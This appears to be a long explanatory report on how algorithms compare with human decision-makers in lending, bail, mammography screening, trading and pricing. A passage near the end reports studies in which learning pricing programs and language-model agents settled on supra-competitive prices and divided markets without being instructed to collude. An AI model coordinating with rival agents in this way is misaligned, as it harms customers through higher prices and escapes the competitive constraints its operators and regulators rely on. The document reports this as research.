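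From 2013, the company sent each application at random either to an underwriter or to software that did the whole job alone. Customers and dealers didn't know about the experiment. According to slides that Jansen and his co-authors presented in 2021, the company randomised about 2 million applications, which led to about 140,000 loans. (The working paper's abstract calls the 140,000 "applications".)

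| | Underwriters | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Profit, as a share of the money invested | 26.4% | 29.1% |
| Loans that default | 23.5% | 21.9% |
| Interest rate | – | 0.44 percentage points higher |

The study's headline figures, 10.2 per cent more profit and 6.8 per cent fewer defaults, come from these differences. Many of the loans were still running when the data ended, so Jansen and colleagues had to estimate their final profit with a model. Roughly 19,000 loans had reached full term and needed no estimate, and on those the software's lead was nearly the same, at 2.5 percentage points.

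Random assignment deals with selective labels. A refused application earns the lender nothing, whoever refused it, so the lender can compare the software with people without knowing whether the refused customers would have repaid. The data contain only the loans that the company made, so they don't directly show whether the software raised its average by approving far fewer people. An early draft of the study, *Human vs. Machine* (2020), notes that the software accounted for about half of the loans, which suggests that it didn't. This is only rough evidence, since the company sent the software more of the applications near the end.

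In the experiment, the software's advantage was largest on difficult loans, contrary to the common argument that underwriters should be kept because they can make sense of messy cases. The software and the underwriters performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex ones, meaning those for which default is hardest to predict, the underwriters' results worsened while the software's stayed fairly steady. The software's lead was about 4.2 percentage points of profit for borrowers who had both a low credit score and heavy debts relative to their income, compared with 1.8 for everyone else.

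### Why the underwriters did worse

Jansen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that people can keep only so many facts in mind, which fits the results on complex loans. The other is that underwriters had reasons to make loans that were bad for the company. Sasha Indarte, an economist at Wharton who discussed the paper at a conference in 2021, put the underwriters' pay at an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly amount that depended on how their loans performed. An underwriter who offered a low interest rate was more likely to win the loan and collect the payment, and the company bore most of the loss if the rate was too low for the risk.

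The evidence for this comes from one of the company's rules. To lend a high-risk borrower more than 125 per cent of the car's value, such as more than $12,500 on a car worth $10,000, an underwriter needed an exception and had to charge more. Just below that limit, a risky borrower could still get an attractive rate. The underwriters' loans clustered at the limit, and those borrowers had lower credit scores, heavier debts and more past bankruptcies than the software's borrowers there. The software's lead in profit was 7.5 percentage points at the limit and 2.3 for loans close to it.

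Indarte questioned whether limited attention and pay are separate explanations. Complex loans may be the easiest for underwriters to manipulate for their own gain, so the results on complexity could also be evidence about pay. She suggested checking whether complex loans clustered near the 125 per cent line more often than simple ones. If the main problem is limited attention, software is a natural remedy for the lender, but if it is the $41, a different pay scheme might recover some of the profit with the same staff.

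The results may not carry over to other kinds of lending. Indarte pointed out that loans to small businesses depend more on information that isn't on a form, and that people try hard to keep up payments on a car they need for work. She also asked whether the extra profit would last if every lender used similar software. The software did better by the lender's standard, but the study doesn't show whether borrowers were better off. They defaulted less often but paid more interest.

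### How to read a comparison

Anyone reading a claim that an algorithm beats people, or that people beat an algorithm, can check it with five questions.

1. Did both sides decide the same cases? Random assignment is the best guarantee. Without it, one side may have had easier work, which is also the difficulty in comparing driverless taxis with human drivers. Grove and Meehl left out studies that let experts skip the hard cases while the formula had to answer every one. Even with randomisation it helps to see the data on refused applicants, which Indarte wanted in order to confirm that the two groups of car buyers started out alike.

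2. Did both sides have the same information? *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes a test by Dressel and Farid, in which 400 online volunteers read short descriptions of defendants and predicted who would reoffend. They were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. This shows that COMPAS adds little to what an untrained person can get from a few relevant facts. It says much less about judges, who hear a great deal more in court, some of it distracting. If people will have extra information in real use, they should have it in the test too.

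3. Were both sides trying to do the same thing? An underwriter who wants to win contracts will look incompetent on a measure of profit. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail rather than sentencing because the law asks bail judges for little more than a prediction.

4. What does the study do about people who were refused? Some studies ignore them, some fill in their outcomes from similar cases, and some use differences between decision-makers or a randomised trial. The first approach can make almost any algorithm look good. Statisticians are still improving the others. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, welcomes a set of methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues that puts some of the existing rules of thumb on a firmer footing, with a demonstration on criminal justice data.

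5. Did the algorithm make real decisions, and for how long? The car lender's software did so for years, with real money, while the New York algorithm has only re-decided old cases. A long trial can still miss a shock that the training data didn't contain. Khoei (2026), in *When Models Fail*, suggests that this risk is one reason why many car lenders still employ underwriters.

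## Dividing the decision between people and the algorithm

Courts, hospitals and lenders don't have to choose between a person and an algorithm. They can involve both, hoping that the person will notice what the algorithm misses. There are four common ways to divide the work:

| Arrangement | Example | What it needs to beat the better of the two working alone |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm advises | A doctor looks at a risk score before choosing a treatment | The person knows something useful that the algorithm doesn't, and gives its advice the right weight |
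| A person may override it | The software's decision on a loan stands unless an officer changes it | Overrides prevent more harm than they cause |
| Cases are triaged | Software settles simple claims and sends the rest to staff | The sorting sends each case to whoever handles that kind better |
| The algorithm decides alone | A bank's software blocks a card payment | It can't beat itself, but if it is the better of the two it can match that standard at a lower cost |

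The first two overlap in practice. A bail judge formally receives only advice, but researchers usually call it an override when the judge departs from that advice.

### The arithmetic of combining

Suppose a valuer's estimates of house prices have a typical error of £20,000, an algorithm's have a typical error of £10,000, and the two sets of errors are unrelated. If the valuer averages the two estimates, the typical error is about £11,200, which is worse than using the algorithm alone. If she gives the algorithm four times as much weight as her own estimate, the error falls to about £8,900. Her knowledge is therefore worth using, but only if she gives it little enough weight. If her errors tend to go in the same direction as the algorithm's, with a correlation of 0.5 or more in this example, giving her estimate any weight won't improve on the algorithm.

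Overrides are easier to count. Suppose an algorithm gets 150 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and a person working alone would get 200 wrong. The person reviews the algorithm's decisions and reverses 100.

- If 60 of the reversals are right, the total number of mistakes falls to 130.
- If only 40 are right, it rises to 170.

Even the worse result has fewer mistakes than the 200 the person makes alone. A hospital that compared it only with doctors working alone would call it a success, although the hospital would make fewer mistakes if it ignored the doctors' changes. Good overrides are also hard to make. Someone who reversed this algorithm's decisions at random would be right only 15 per cent of the time, and less often as the algorithm improves.

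*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person and the AI. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. Combinations tended to outperform both the person and the AI when the person alone was better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This may be because people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. An average over so many different tasks doesn't settle whether a particular court or bank will gain.

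### Too little trust and too much

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments in which people could bet on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it beat the person. This reluctance is now called algorithm aversion. Participants forgave people's mistakes more readily than the model's. In later experiments, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

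Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency in 2019. Participants gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. The two sets of results are compatible, since most participants in the 2019 study hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. People may trust an algorithm too much until they see it make a mistake, and too little afterwards.

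Telling people to trust AI more, or less, is poor general advice. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes an experiment with 758 knowledge workers, run with the Boston Consulting Group. AI help improved their work on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed about equally difficult. The workers needed to know which tasks AI would help with, and they couldn't judge that from how difficult a task seemed.

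### Who has the final say, and how hard people work

People may also stop checking. In the model by Athey and colleagues, an organisation must weigh how much an AI discourages human effort against the risk that a person with the final say will choose what suits them rather than the organisation.

Let E be the chance that the AI finds the organisation's best option, which is worth 1. Let e be the person's effort, measured as the chance that they find out what each option is worth. The person prefers a different option, which is worth α to the organisation. The organisation can then expect:

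- E + (1 − E) × e × α if the AI has the final say
- e × α + (1 − e) × E if the person has the final say

This example assumes an AI that succeeds 80 per cent of the time and uses the effort levels given earlier for this model: 1 without an AI, 0.2 if the AI has the final say and 0.6 if the person does.

| | Interests nearly aligned (α = 0.9) | Interests further apart (α = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.90 | 0.70 |
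| AI has the final say | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Person has the final say | 0.86 | 0.74 |

The organisation should give the AI authority when its interests are far from the person's, even though the person will then make less effort. If their interests nearly align, the person should have the final say, and in this example the organisation would do better still without the AI. That last result is extreme because this version of the model assumes that the person always succeeds when working alone. The model also allows for an "antagonistic" AI, which an organisation biases towards options its staff dislike so that they stay alert. A model alone is not enough reason to try this, but the result shows how much the model's conclusions depend on effort.

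In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs. According to Big Think, recruiters with the better AI did worse than those with a weaker one. Those with the better AI spent less time on each CV and followed the recommendations blindly, while the others stayed more critical and improved their own skills. This supports the model's main mechanism. It also means an employer can't assess a new version of its software by accuracy alone.

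### Measuring judges' overrides

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied how bail judges overrode an algorithm's recommendations, using 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city. The judges received a report with risk scores and a recommendation. The algorithm recommended jail for about 16 per cent of defendants, those with the highest score for risk of a new arrest. Judges released 54 per cent of these defendants and detained 12 per cent of those the algorithm would have released.

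A judge might override the algorithm because she is more lenient, or because she disagrees about who is dangerous. To separate the two, Angelova and her co-authors compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

1. They recorded what share of defendants the judge released, and what share of those people missed court or were arrested again. They call the second figure the misconduct rate.
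2. They estimated the misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores.
3. They subtracted the algorithm's rate from the judge's.

If a judge released 90 per cent of defendants, for example, they compared her with an algorithm that also released 90 per cent. If she ranked defendants in the same order as the algorithm, the difference would be zero, however lenient she was.

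Step 2 has the selective labels problem, because judges jailed some of the people the algorithm would have released. The solution again uses differences between judges, whose cases depended largely on which shift they worked. Angelova and her co-authors chose many cut-off scores and, for each one, looked at all the defendants who scored below it. For each judge, they plotted these defendants' misconduct rate against the share released, then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. They didn't have to extend it far beyond the data, because many judges released almost everyone with a low score.

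Defendants' misconduct rate was on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm's. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 per cent did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random. The results were similar when misconduct meant only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, so a different view of which outcome matters most doesn't explain the judges' worse performance.

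In the study, 15.9 per cent of the defendants whom judges released missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if everybody were released. Releasing everybody would lower the rate but raise the number of incidents from about 132 to 147 per 1,000 defendants, because judges released only 83 per cent of defendants.

### What the better judges seem to know

The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. The margin of error on that share is about 12 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from close to zero to about a fifth. The evidence that judges differ in skill looks stronger. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance.

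Better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar in the data. They seem to differ in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. For each group, Angelova and her co-authors fitted a formula that predicted the judges' decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges did better than their formula, so they were adding something useful, while the worse judges did worse than theirs, as Goldberg's clinicians had.

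In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to a defendant's mental health, drug or alcohol problems and money. The worse ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Court records showed other habits of the worse judges:

- They gave too much weight to an address in another state.
- They set cash bail more often, while the better judges more often required treatment or counselling.
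- They jailed more low-risk people after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

These comparisons are only suggestive. A judge went into the better group unless there was at least a 90 per cent probability that she did worse than the algorithm, so the group probably includes some judges who did worse. Former police officers were less likely to be in this group, but experience, sex, race and political party made no clear difference. The individual estimates are too noisy to identify the best judges reliably, so the court can't simply give those judges the right to override the algorithm.

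The judges also had little chance to learn about each defendant. They usually decided from the written report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Judges who hear both sides at length might override the algorithm more successfully, or the extra information might just distract them.

### A recommendation changes the judge's incentives

Kentucky judges already had access to defendants' risk levels when a law took effect in June 2011. The law recommended that they not require cash bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction.

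The recommendation followed directly from the risk level, so if it worked only by informing judges, it should have changed nothing. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones, which had no recommendation, before and after the law. Decisions without cash bail rose by about 50 per cent in the cases with a recommendation. Some of that rise could have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels and now had to consider them. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whose low risk was already obvious.

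Albright's explanation is that judges want to avoid blame. A judge who releases someone without cash bail looks foolish if that person commits a crime, while nobody can check whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. Suppose cash bail leads to jail half the time, and the judge minds a visible failure ten times as much as jailing someone. She will then require cash bail once the risk of misconduct exceeds 5 per cent. If she can point to an official recommendation, she may mind a failure only half as much, and her threshold rises to 10 per cent even though her estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

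The data fit this account, but they don't rule out others. Judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because departing from it meant giving a reason, even one as short as "flight risk". Whoever writes the recommendation has considerable power under any of these explanations. Before the law took effect, judges had waived cash bail in 32 per cent of cases. The state set its cut-off so that the recommendation covered 90 per cent of cases.

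### A randomised trial of a pretrial score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. It counted two kinds of mistake: requiring cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested again, and releasing someone without cash bail who was arrested again.

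Nobody can directly observe the first kind, needless cash bail, but random assignment lets researchers measure how the score changes it. The cases with and without the score should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble. If the score leads the judge to release more of those people without cash bail, the share who needlessly receive it must fall by the same amount.

The judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when it was visible. Showing it had no statistically significant effect on either kind of mistake (needless cash bail or a release that ends in a new arrest) or on their total. Following the recommendation automatically would have been harsher than the judge's own decisions, with more needless cash bail. The judge's decisions were clearly preferable if a needless cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends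 in a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better. Llama 3, an open language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts.

This does not necessarily contradict the finding by Angelova and her co-authors that most judges did worse than an algorithm, because the two studies measured different things. Angelova's team set the algorithm's release rate equal to each judge's, so they compared only how well the judge and the algorithm ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and his co-authors evaluated the algorithm's actual recommendations, which also depend on its threshold. An algorithm that ranked defendants well but used too strict a threshold would do well in the first study and badly in the second. The Wisconsin results also come from one county and about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, so the final analysis may differ.

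### What loan officers learn by talking to borrowers

At a lender in Zhejiang, China, loan officers decided alone until 2020, and software decided alone from 2021. Since mid-2023, officers have made the final decision after seeing the software's recommendation. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, examined 18,490 small-business loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The software recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. A randomly assigned officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour.

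The average loan earned 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 if the company had followed the software. The officers' changes reduced profit on about 43 per cent of loans, so the small average gain hides many losses. Chen and colleagues looked for circumstances that went with better or worse changes. Their results work out as follows, in percentage points of the amount lent:

| Circumstance | Difference in what the officer added |
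|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
| Officer noted an explanation for a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.44 |
| Officer wrote long comments | +0.37 |
| Loan approved at a busy time of day | −0.23 |
| Officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same hometown | −1.00 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

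The first three rows concern soft information, meaning facts that are hard to put on a form. One officer recorded that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to help the business. The software used more than 20,000 variables, but an officer could learn about the daughters only by asking. Chen and colleagues attribute the last row to algorithm aversion, reasoning that officers should have known the software handled complicated debts better. The officers may instead have found those cases hard.

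In July 2024 the company began assessing officers on defaults as well as the number of approvals. Some soft information then added more profit and hometown ties did less damage, but the losses that Chen and colleagues attribute to aversion and tiredness grew. Evidently, pay can make officers more careful about whom they favour without making them better at recognising when the software's assessment is more reliable than their own.

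The average gain of about 1,000 yuan is the weakest part of the study. Chen and colleagues could not observe what each loan would have earned on the software's terms, so they assumed that borrowers would have defaulted just as often. The gain came mainly from officers approving larger loans than the software recommended. Very few borrowers ultimately failed to repay, partly because the company pursued them hard, sometimes through their relatives. Lending more would be less profitable in a year when more borrowers failed to repay. A field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta gives firmer support for discretion. They gave half of a group of trade-credit lenders more room to depart from an automated recommendation, and those lenders reduced their credit risk more than the others did.

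### Choosing which cases to hand over

Triage means a person doesn't have to review every decision, but someone still has to sort the cases, often without seeing the information the algorithm uses. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) study a person who either decides a case alone or hands it to the algorithm without reviewing its choice. They show that the algorithm that performs best on its own may not be the best one to hand cases to.

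A traveller might use software to book personal trips but book business trips herself. The software has today's fares but no data on which kind of trip it is booking. Suppose it should pay at most £200 for a personal trip and £600 for a business one. If its designer trains it equally on both, its limit will be £400, which is wrong by £200 for every trip. If the designer trains it only on personal trips, its limit will be right whenever she uses it and £400 too low for the business trips she books herself. The traveller would be better off with the second version, even though a test on all trips would favour the first.

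Designers can watch which cases people hand over, retrain the software on those cases, and repeat. Greenwood and her co-authors found in simulations that this often works quite well, though it can miss the best design. In general, finding the best design is computationally hard.

### Triage in breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial tested whether software could decide which mammograms needed two readings. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Earlier results from the trial showed a 44 per cent reduction in reading. A single reading of every mammogram would have saved 50 per cent, so only a few can have gone to a second radiologist.

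Reading less could cause radiologists to miss cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two methods.

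| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity: share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The data are compatible with a range from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The researchers had decided beforehand that AI would count as non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more. The upper limit of 1.18 is just below 1.20, so AI met this criterion.

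Passing means that AI-supported screening is unlikely to be worse by more than a margin the researchers considered acceptable. It doesn't show that the two methods are equally good, or that AI prevents interval cancers. This trial could not satisfy someone who would accept an increase of at most 10 per cent. The margin is a judgement about how much extra risk is worth taking to save radiologists' time, and patients might set it differently.

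The higher sensitivity is better evidence of an improvement, because a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.031). But sensitivity was a secondary outcome. The trial also tested the sorting and the marks on the images together, so the marks may account for some or all of the increase. The women haven't been followed long enough to show whether fewer of them die.

Triage suits mammography because a wrong score rarely leaves a woman unprotected. If the software gives a cancer a score of only 3, one radiologist may still find it. Letting the software clear the lowest-scoring mammograms by itself would save radiologists much more reading, but none of them would see a cancer it had scored too low, and MASAI didn't test this approach.

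## What happens when conditions change or others react

The Swedish screening trial tested its software on one country's mammograms, and the American car lender ran its experiment in years of steady economic growth. Their results may not hold elsewhere or later. An algorithm can pass a fair test and then fail because conditions change, it interacts with other algorithms, or people learn how it works and respond.

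### Distribution shift

For each past borrower, a lending algorithm has some facts x, such as income and debts, and an outcome y, such as default. The pattern it learns from has two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Distribution shift is a change that makes new cases differ from the training data. In lending, the change can be in the mix of applicants, P(x), or in the chance of default for an applicant with given characteristics, P(y | x).

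If the lender opens a branch in a poorer city, its mix of applicants changes. The lender can see this as soon as the applications arrive, and the software may still judge each applicant correctly if it learned from enough similar people. If a large employer closes, applicants look the same as last year's but default more often, and the lender finds out only when payments stop. The lender expected to earn £200 on the woman with an 8 per cent chance of default. If a recession raises everyone's risk by half, her risk rises to 12 per cent and the lender should expect to lose £200, but the software still scores her at 8 per cent and approves her.

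### Car loans in the pandemic

Khoei studied this kind of change in American car loans made between 2018 and 2022. Lenders that sell bundles of car loans to investors must publish details of every loan, including whether software or a person approved it. At the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen, the share of loans approved by software jumped at certain credit-score cut-offs. At Nissan, it rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. Borrowers who score 719 and 721 are nearly identical, so a difference in their default rates probably comes from how the lender handled them. Khoei used 179,968 loans within 20 points of a cut-off to check whether this difference changed after the pandemic began.

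Before the pandemic, software and staff did about equally well on these loans. Afterwards, loans approved by software were more likely to default, by 3.6 percentage points within one year, 9.1 within two and 14.3 within three.

These estimates are surprisingly large, since only 2.7 per cent of all the loans in this sample defaulted within three years. They apply only to the minority of borrowers whose treatment depended on the cut-off. They also come from dividing the change in defaults at the cut-off by the change in the chance of automated approval, and both changes are small. In the pandemic period, crossing a cut-off raised the chance of automated approval by about 5.5 percentage points, so an estimated effect of 14.3 points corresponds to a difference of about 0.8 points in actual defaults. If anything else that affects defaults also changed at the cut-off, the method would multiply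 its effect by about 18.

Khoei's other comparison gives more believable figures. It compares lenders that used only software, such as Capital One and Ford Credit, with lenders that used both software and staff, such as Toyota and Ally. After the pandemic began, the three-year default rate rose by 2.6 percentage points more at the software-only lenders. The average rate in the sample was 4.7 per cent. The increase was concentrated among borrowers with low credit scores, low incomes or large loans relative to the car's value. But these are different companies with different customers, whom the pandemic may have affected differently.

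According to Khoei, underwriters did better because they noticed that payment holidays and government cheques had temporarily raised people's credit scores. They responded with smaller and shorter loans, while the software carried on as before. Khoei infers this from the loan terms, but a draft circulated in July 2025 found no significant change in those terms. It also found that software had done better than underwriters before the pandemic. The September draft reversed both findings. The direction of the main result did not change between drafts, but its size and cause are much less certain.

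The gap narrowed over the next three years, probably because lenders retrained their models on newer loans. *Model Risk Under CECL*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Canals-Cerda (2026), suggests that they could have done so sooner. It finds that even a lender with tens of millions of loans can build and deploy a range of forecasting models quickly, without losing accuracy. But those models forecast losses on existing loans, and a lender that changes its approval rules also has to check that the new rules don't discriminate.

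The randomised experiment by Jansen and colleagues remains the stronger evidence about ordinary years. Together, the two studies suggest that software usually reduces defaults slightly but occasionally increases them by more. Jansen and colleagues found about 7 per cent fewer defaults with software, while Khoei's comparison of lenders implies about 55 per cent more during the shock. On those figures, software reduces total defaults if shocks occur in fewer than about one year in nine. This is only a rough guide because the borrowers in the two studies were very different, and it ignores the risk that a lender goes bankrupt in the bad year.

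### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Outside events such as a pandemic can change conditions, but algorithms can also change them for each other within minutes. The standard account of the best-known case is the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, written by staff of two American financial regulators. It concerns the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Share prices had already been falling that day because of the European debt crisis, and there were fewer buyers than usual.

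1. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many, using some manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time.
2. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than a few thousand, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 again. Trading volume rose, and the fund's algorithm therefore sold faster. The price fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes.
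3. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell by another 1.7 per cent.
4. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover.
5. The trouble had already spread to individual shares. Many firms' trading programs had paused automatically, and some firms withdrew from the market. Orders to sell at any price met token bids that nobody had expected to use, and some shares changed hands for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

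The fund's rule for how fast to sell caused much of the damage. Each minute, the algorithm sells 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute. If the market trades 30,000 contracts, it sells 2,700 in the next minute. If high-frequency traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 60,000, it sells 5,400, although no new buyer has appeared. On 6 May, volume was no longer a fair guide to how much a seller could sell without moving the price, though it is in calm markets.

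The crash can happen without any program in this chain malfunctioning. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three previous days. Together with other short-term traders, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000. Testing each program separately on ordinary days would not have revealed the problem.

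How much blame the fund deserves is still in dispute. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, while longer-term sellers as a whole had sold more than 80,000. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. Economists disagree about how much those orders contributed to the crash.

### High prices without an agreement

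Competing algorithms can also settle into a stable pattern that suits their owners and harms customers. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated sellers whose prices were set by Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error. For each set of prices in the previous round, the program keeps an estimate of how profitable each possible price would be in the long run. After every round it updates the estimate for the price it chose:

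new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for next round)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on future profit. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. It can't communicate with its rivals, and nobody tells it to cooperate.

The programs consistently learned to charge prices above the level that competition would produce, and they kept prices high by responding to cuts. When one seller undercut the other, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. An invented example shows why this discourages undercutting. Two shops each make £100 profit a week at the high price and £60 at the competitive price. A shop that undercuts makes £150 in the first week. If its rival's response then holds its profit to £60 a week for three weeks, it makes £330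 over the four weeks, instead of the £400 it would have made by keeping its price high.

*Artificial Collusion* objects that Q-learning finds these strategies only when rivals have committed to the same algorithm, and too slowly to matter to a business. The simulations ran for hundreds of thousands of rounds. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than a thousand years to play 500,000 rounds.

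The objection about speed is weaker for language models, because they have already learned a great deal before they set their first price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that language-model pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small, innocent-looking changes to the wording of their instructions substantially changed how high prices went. Concern about price wars contributed to these results. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market between them. Both studies used artificial markets, so they show what such agents can do but not how often they do it in real markets.

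The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations that suddenly began changing prices more often and responding to rivals faster. In their 2020 working paper, profit margins didn't rise at stations with no local competitor. In places with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software but rose by 28 per cent if both did. The increase began about a year after both adopted it, which would be consistent with the algorithms slowly learning not to undercut each other.

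High prices can also have other causes. In a model by Brown and MacKay, prices rise without any seller learning to punish rivals, because one seller's software can match any cut almost immediately, which makes cutting pointless. Some simulated algorithms may also charge too much because they stopped experimenting before discovering that a lower price would be more profitable. The German results are hard to explain by better demand forecasts, which should have helped isolated stations too, but the results don't show whether the cause was learned punishment or fast matching. Customers pay more either way. The difference matters mainly to the law, because American and European competition law generally prohibits agreements between rivals, and a seller that only observes and responds to a competitor's prices hasn't made one.

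### RealPage and the sharing of rivals' data

Landlords gave the American software company RealPage private information about their rents and vacancies, and its software used the pooled data to recommend rents to them, including to landlords who competed with each other. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued, arguing that this led landlords to coordinate rents instead of competing, and that features of the software discouraged them from lowering rents. RealPage replied that landlords were free to reject its recommendations and that the software sometimes recommended reductions.

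Research by Calder-Wang and Kim supports part of each side's case. In buildings that used pricing software, rents rose more than in other buildings when demand was strong and fell more when it was weak, as they should with an efficient pricing tool. But the pattern of rents fitted coordination better than independent pricing, and the researchers estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of each flat.

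In November 2025 RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement with no fine and no admission of wrongdoing, which needed a judge's approval to become final. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data when recommending rents, and to train its models only on private data at least 12 months old. By then, more than two dozen property companies had agreed to pay over $141 million to settle a private lawsuit by tenants. The settlement regulates the exchange of data, so it would not affect the petrol stations, whose software could work from publicly displayed prices.

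### People who learn the score

Applicants react to algorithms too. Suppose a lender discovers that people with a landline telephone default 5 per cent of the time and people without one 15 per cent. Of 100 applicants, 50 have a landline. Applicants find out what the lender looks for, and 25 of those without a landline have one installed. The lender now sees 75 applicants with a landline and expects 5 per cent of them to default, but the true figure is 8.3 per cent. At the gains and losses used earlier, it loses an average of £500 on each of the 25 newcomers.

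The landline was useful to lenders only while applicants had no reason to fake one. Paying off an old debt, by contrast, may both raise a borrower's score and make them less likely to default. Designers can therefore reduce gaming by favoring facts that are hard to fake or that people can change only by becoming better risks.

Officials may also game the system. In the 1990s Colombia began using a survey of housing, schooling and possessions to give each household a poverty score, and people with low enough scores qualified for subsidised benefits. Camacho and Conover found that after local officials learned the formula, scores began to cluster just below the cut-off of 47, more so where mayoral elections were more competitive. Accurate scores would not bunch at a particular number, so a sudden cluster on the favourable side of a threshold is good evidence of manipulation.

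### Records that follow the patrols

An algorithm's decisions can also distort the data it later learns from. Suppose a city has two districts, A and B, and a police patrol would find exactly one offence a day in either. By chance, past records show 55 offences in A and 45 in B. Each day, software sends the city's only patrol to the district with more recorded offences.

The patrol goes to district A and finds an offence, which adds to A's total, so the software sends it there again the next day. After 100 days the records show 155 offences in A and 45 in district B. After a year A has about 90 per cent of recorded crime, although the districts are equally safe. The software's forecasts also look very accurate, because it predicts an offence in A each day and the patrol finds one.

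More data of the same kind would make the error worse. The city could instead send the patrol to B on one day in ten, chosen at random. Over 100 days, the patrol would find 90 offences in 90 days in A and 10 offences in 10 days in B, which is one a day in both.

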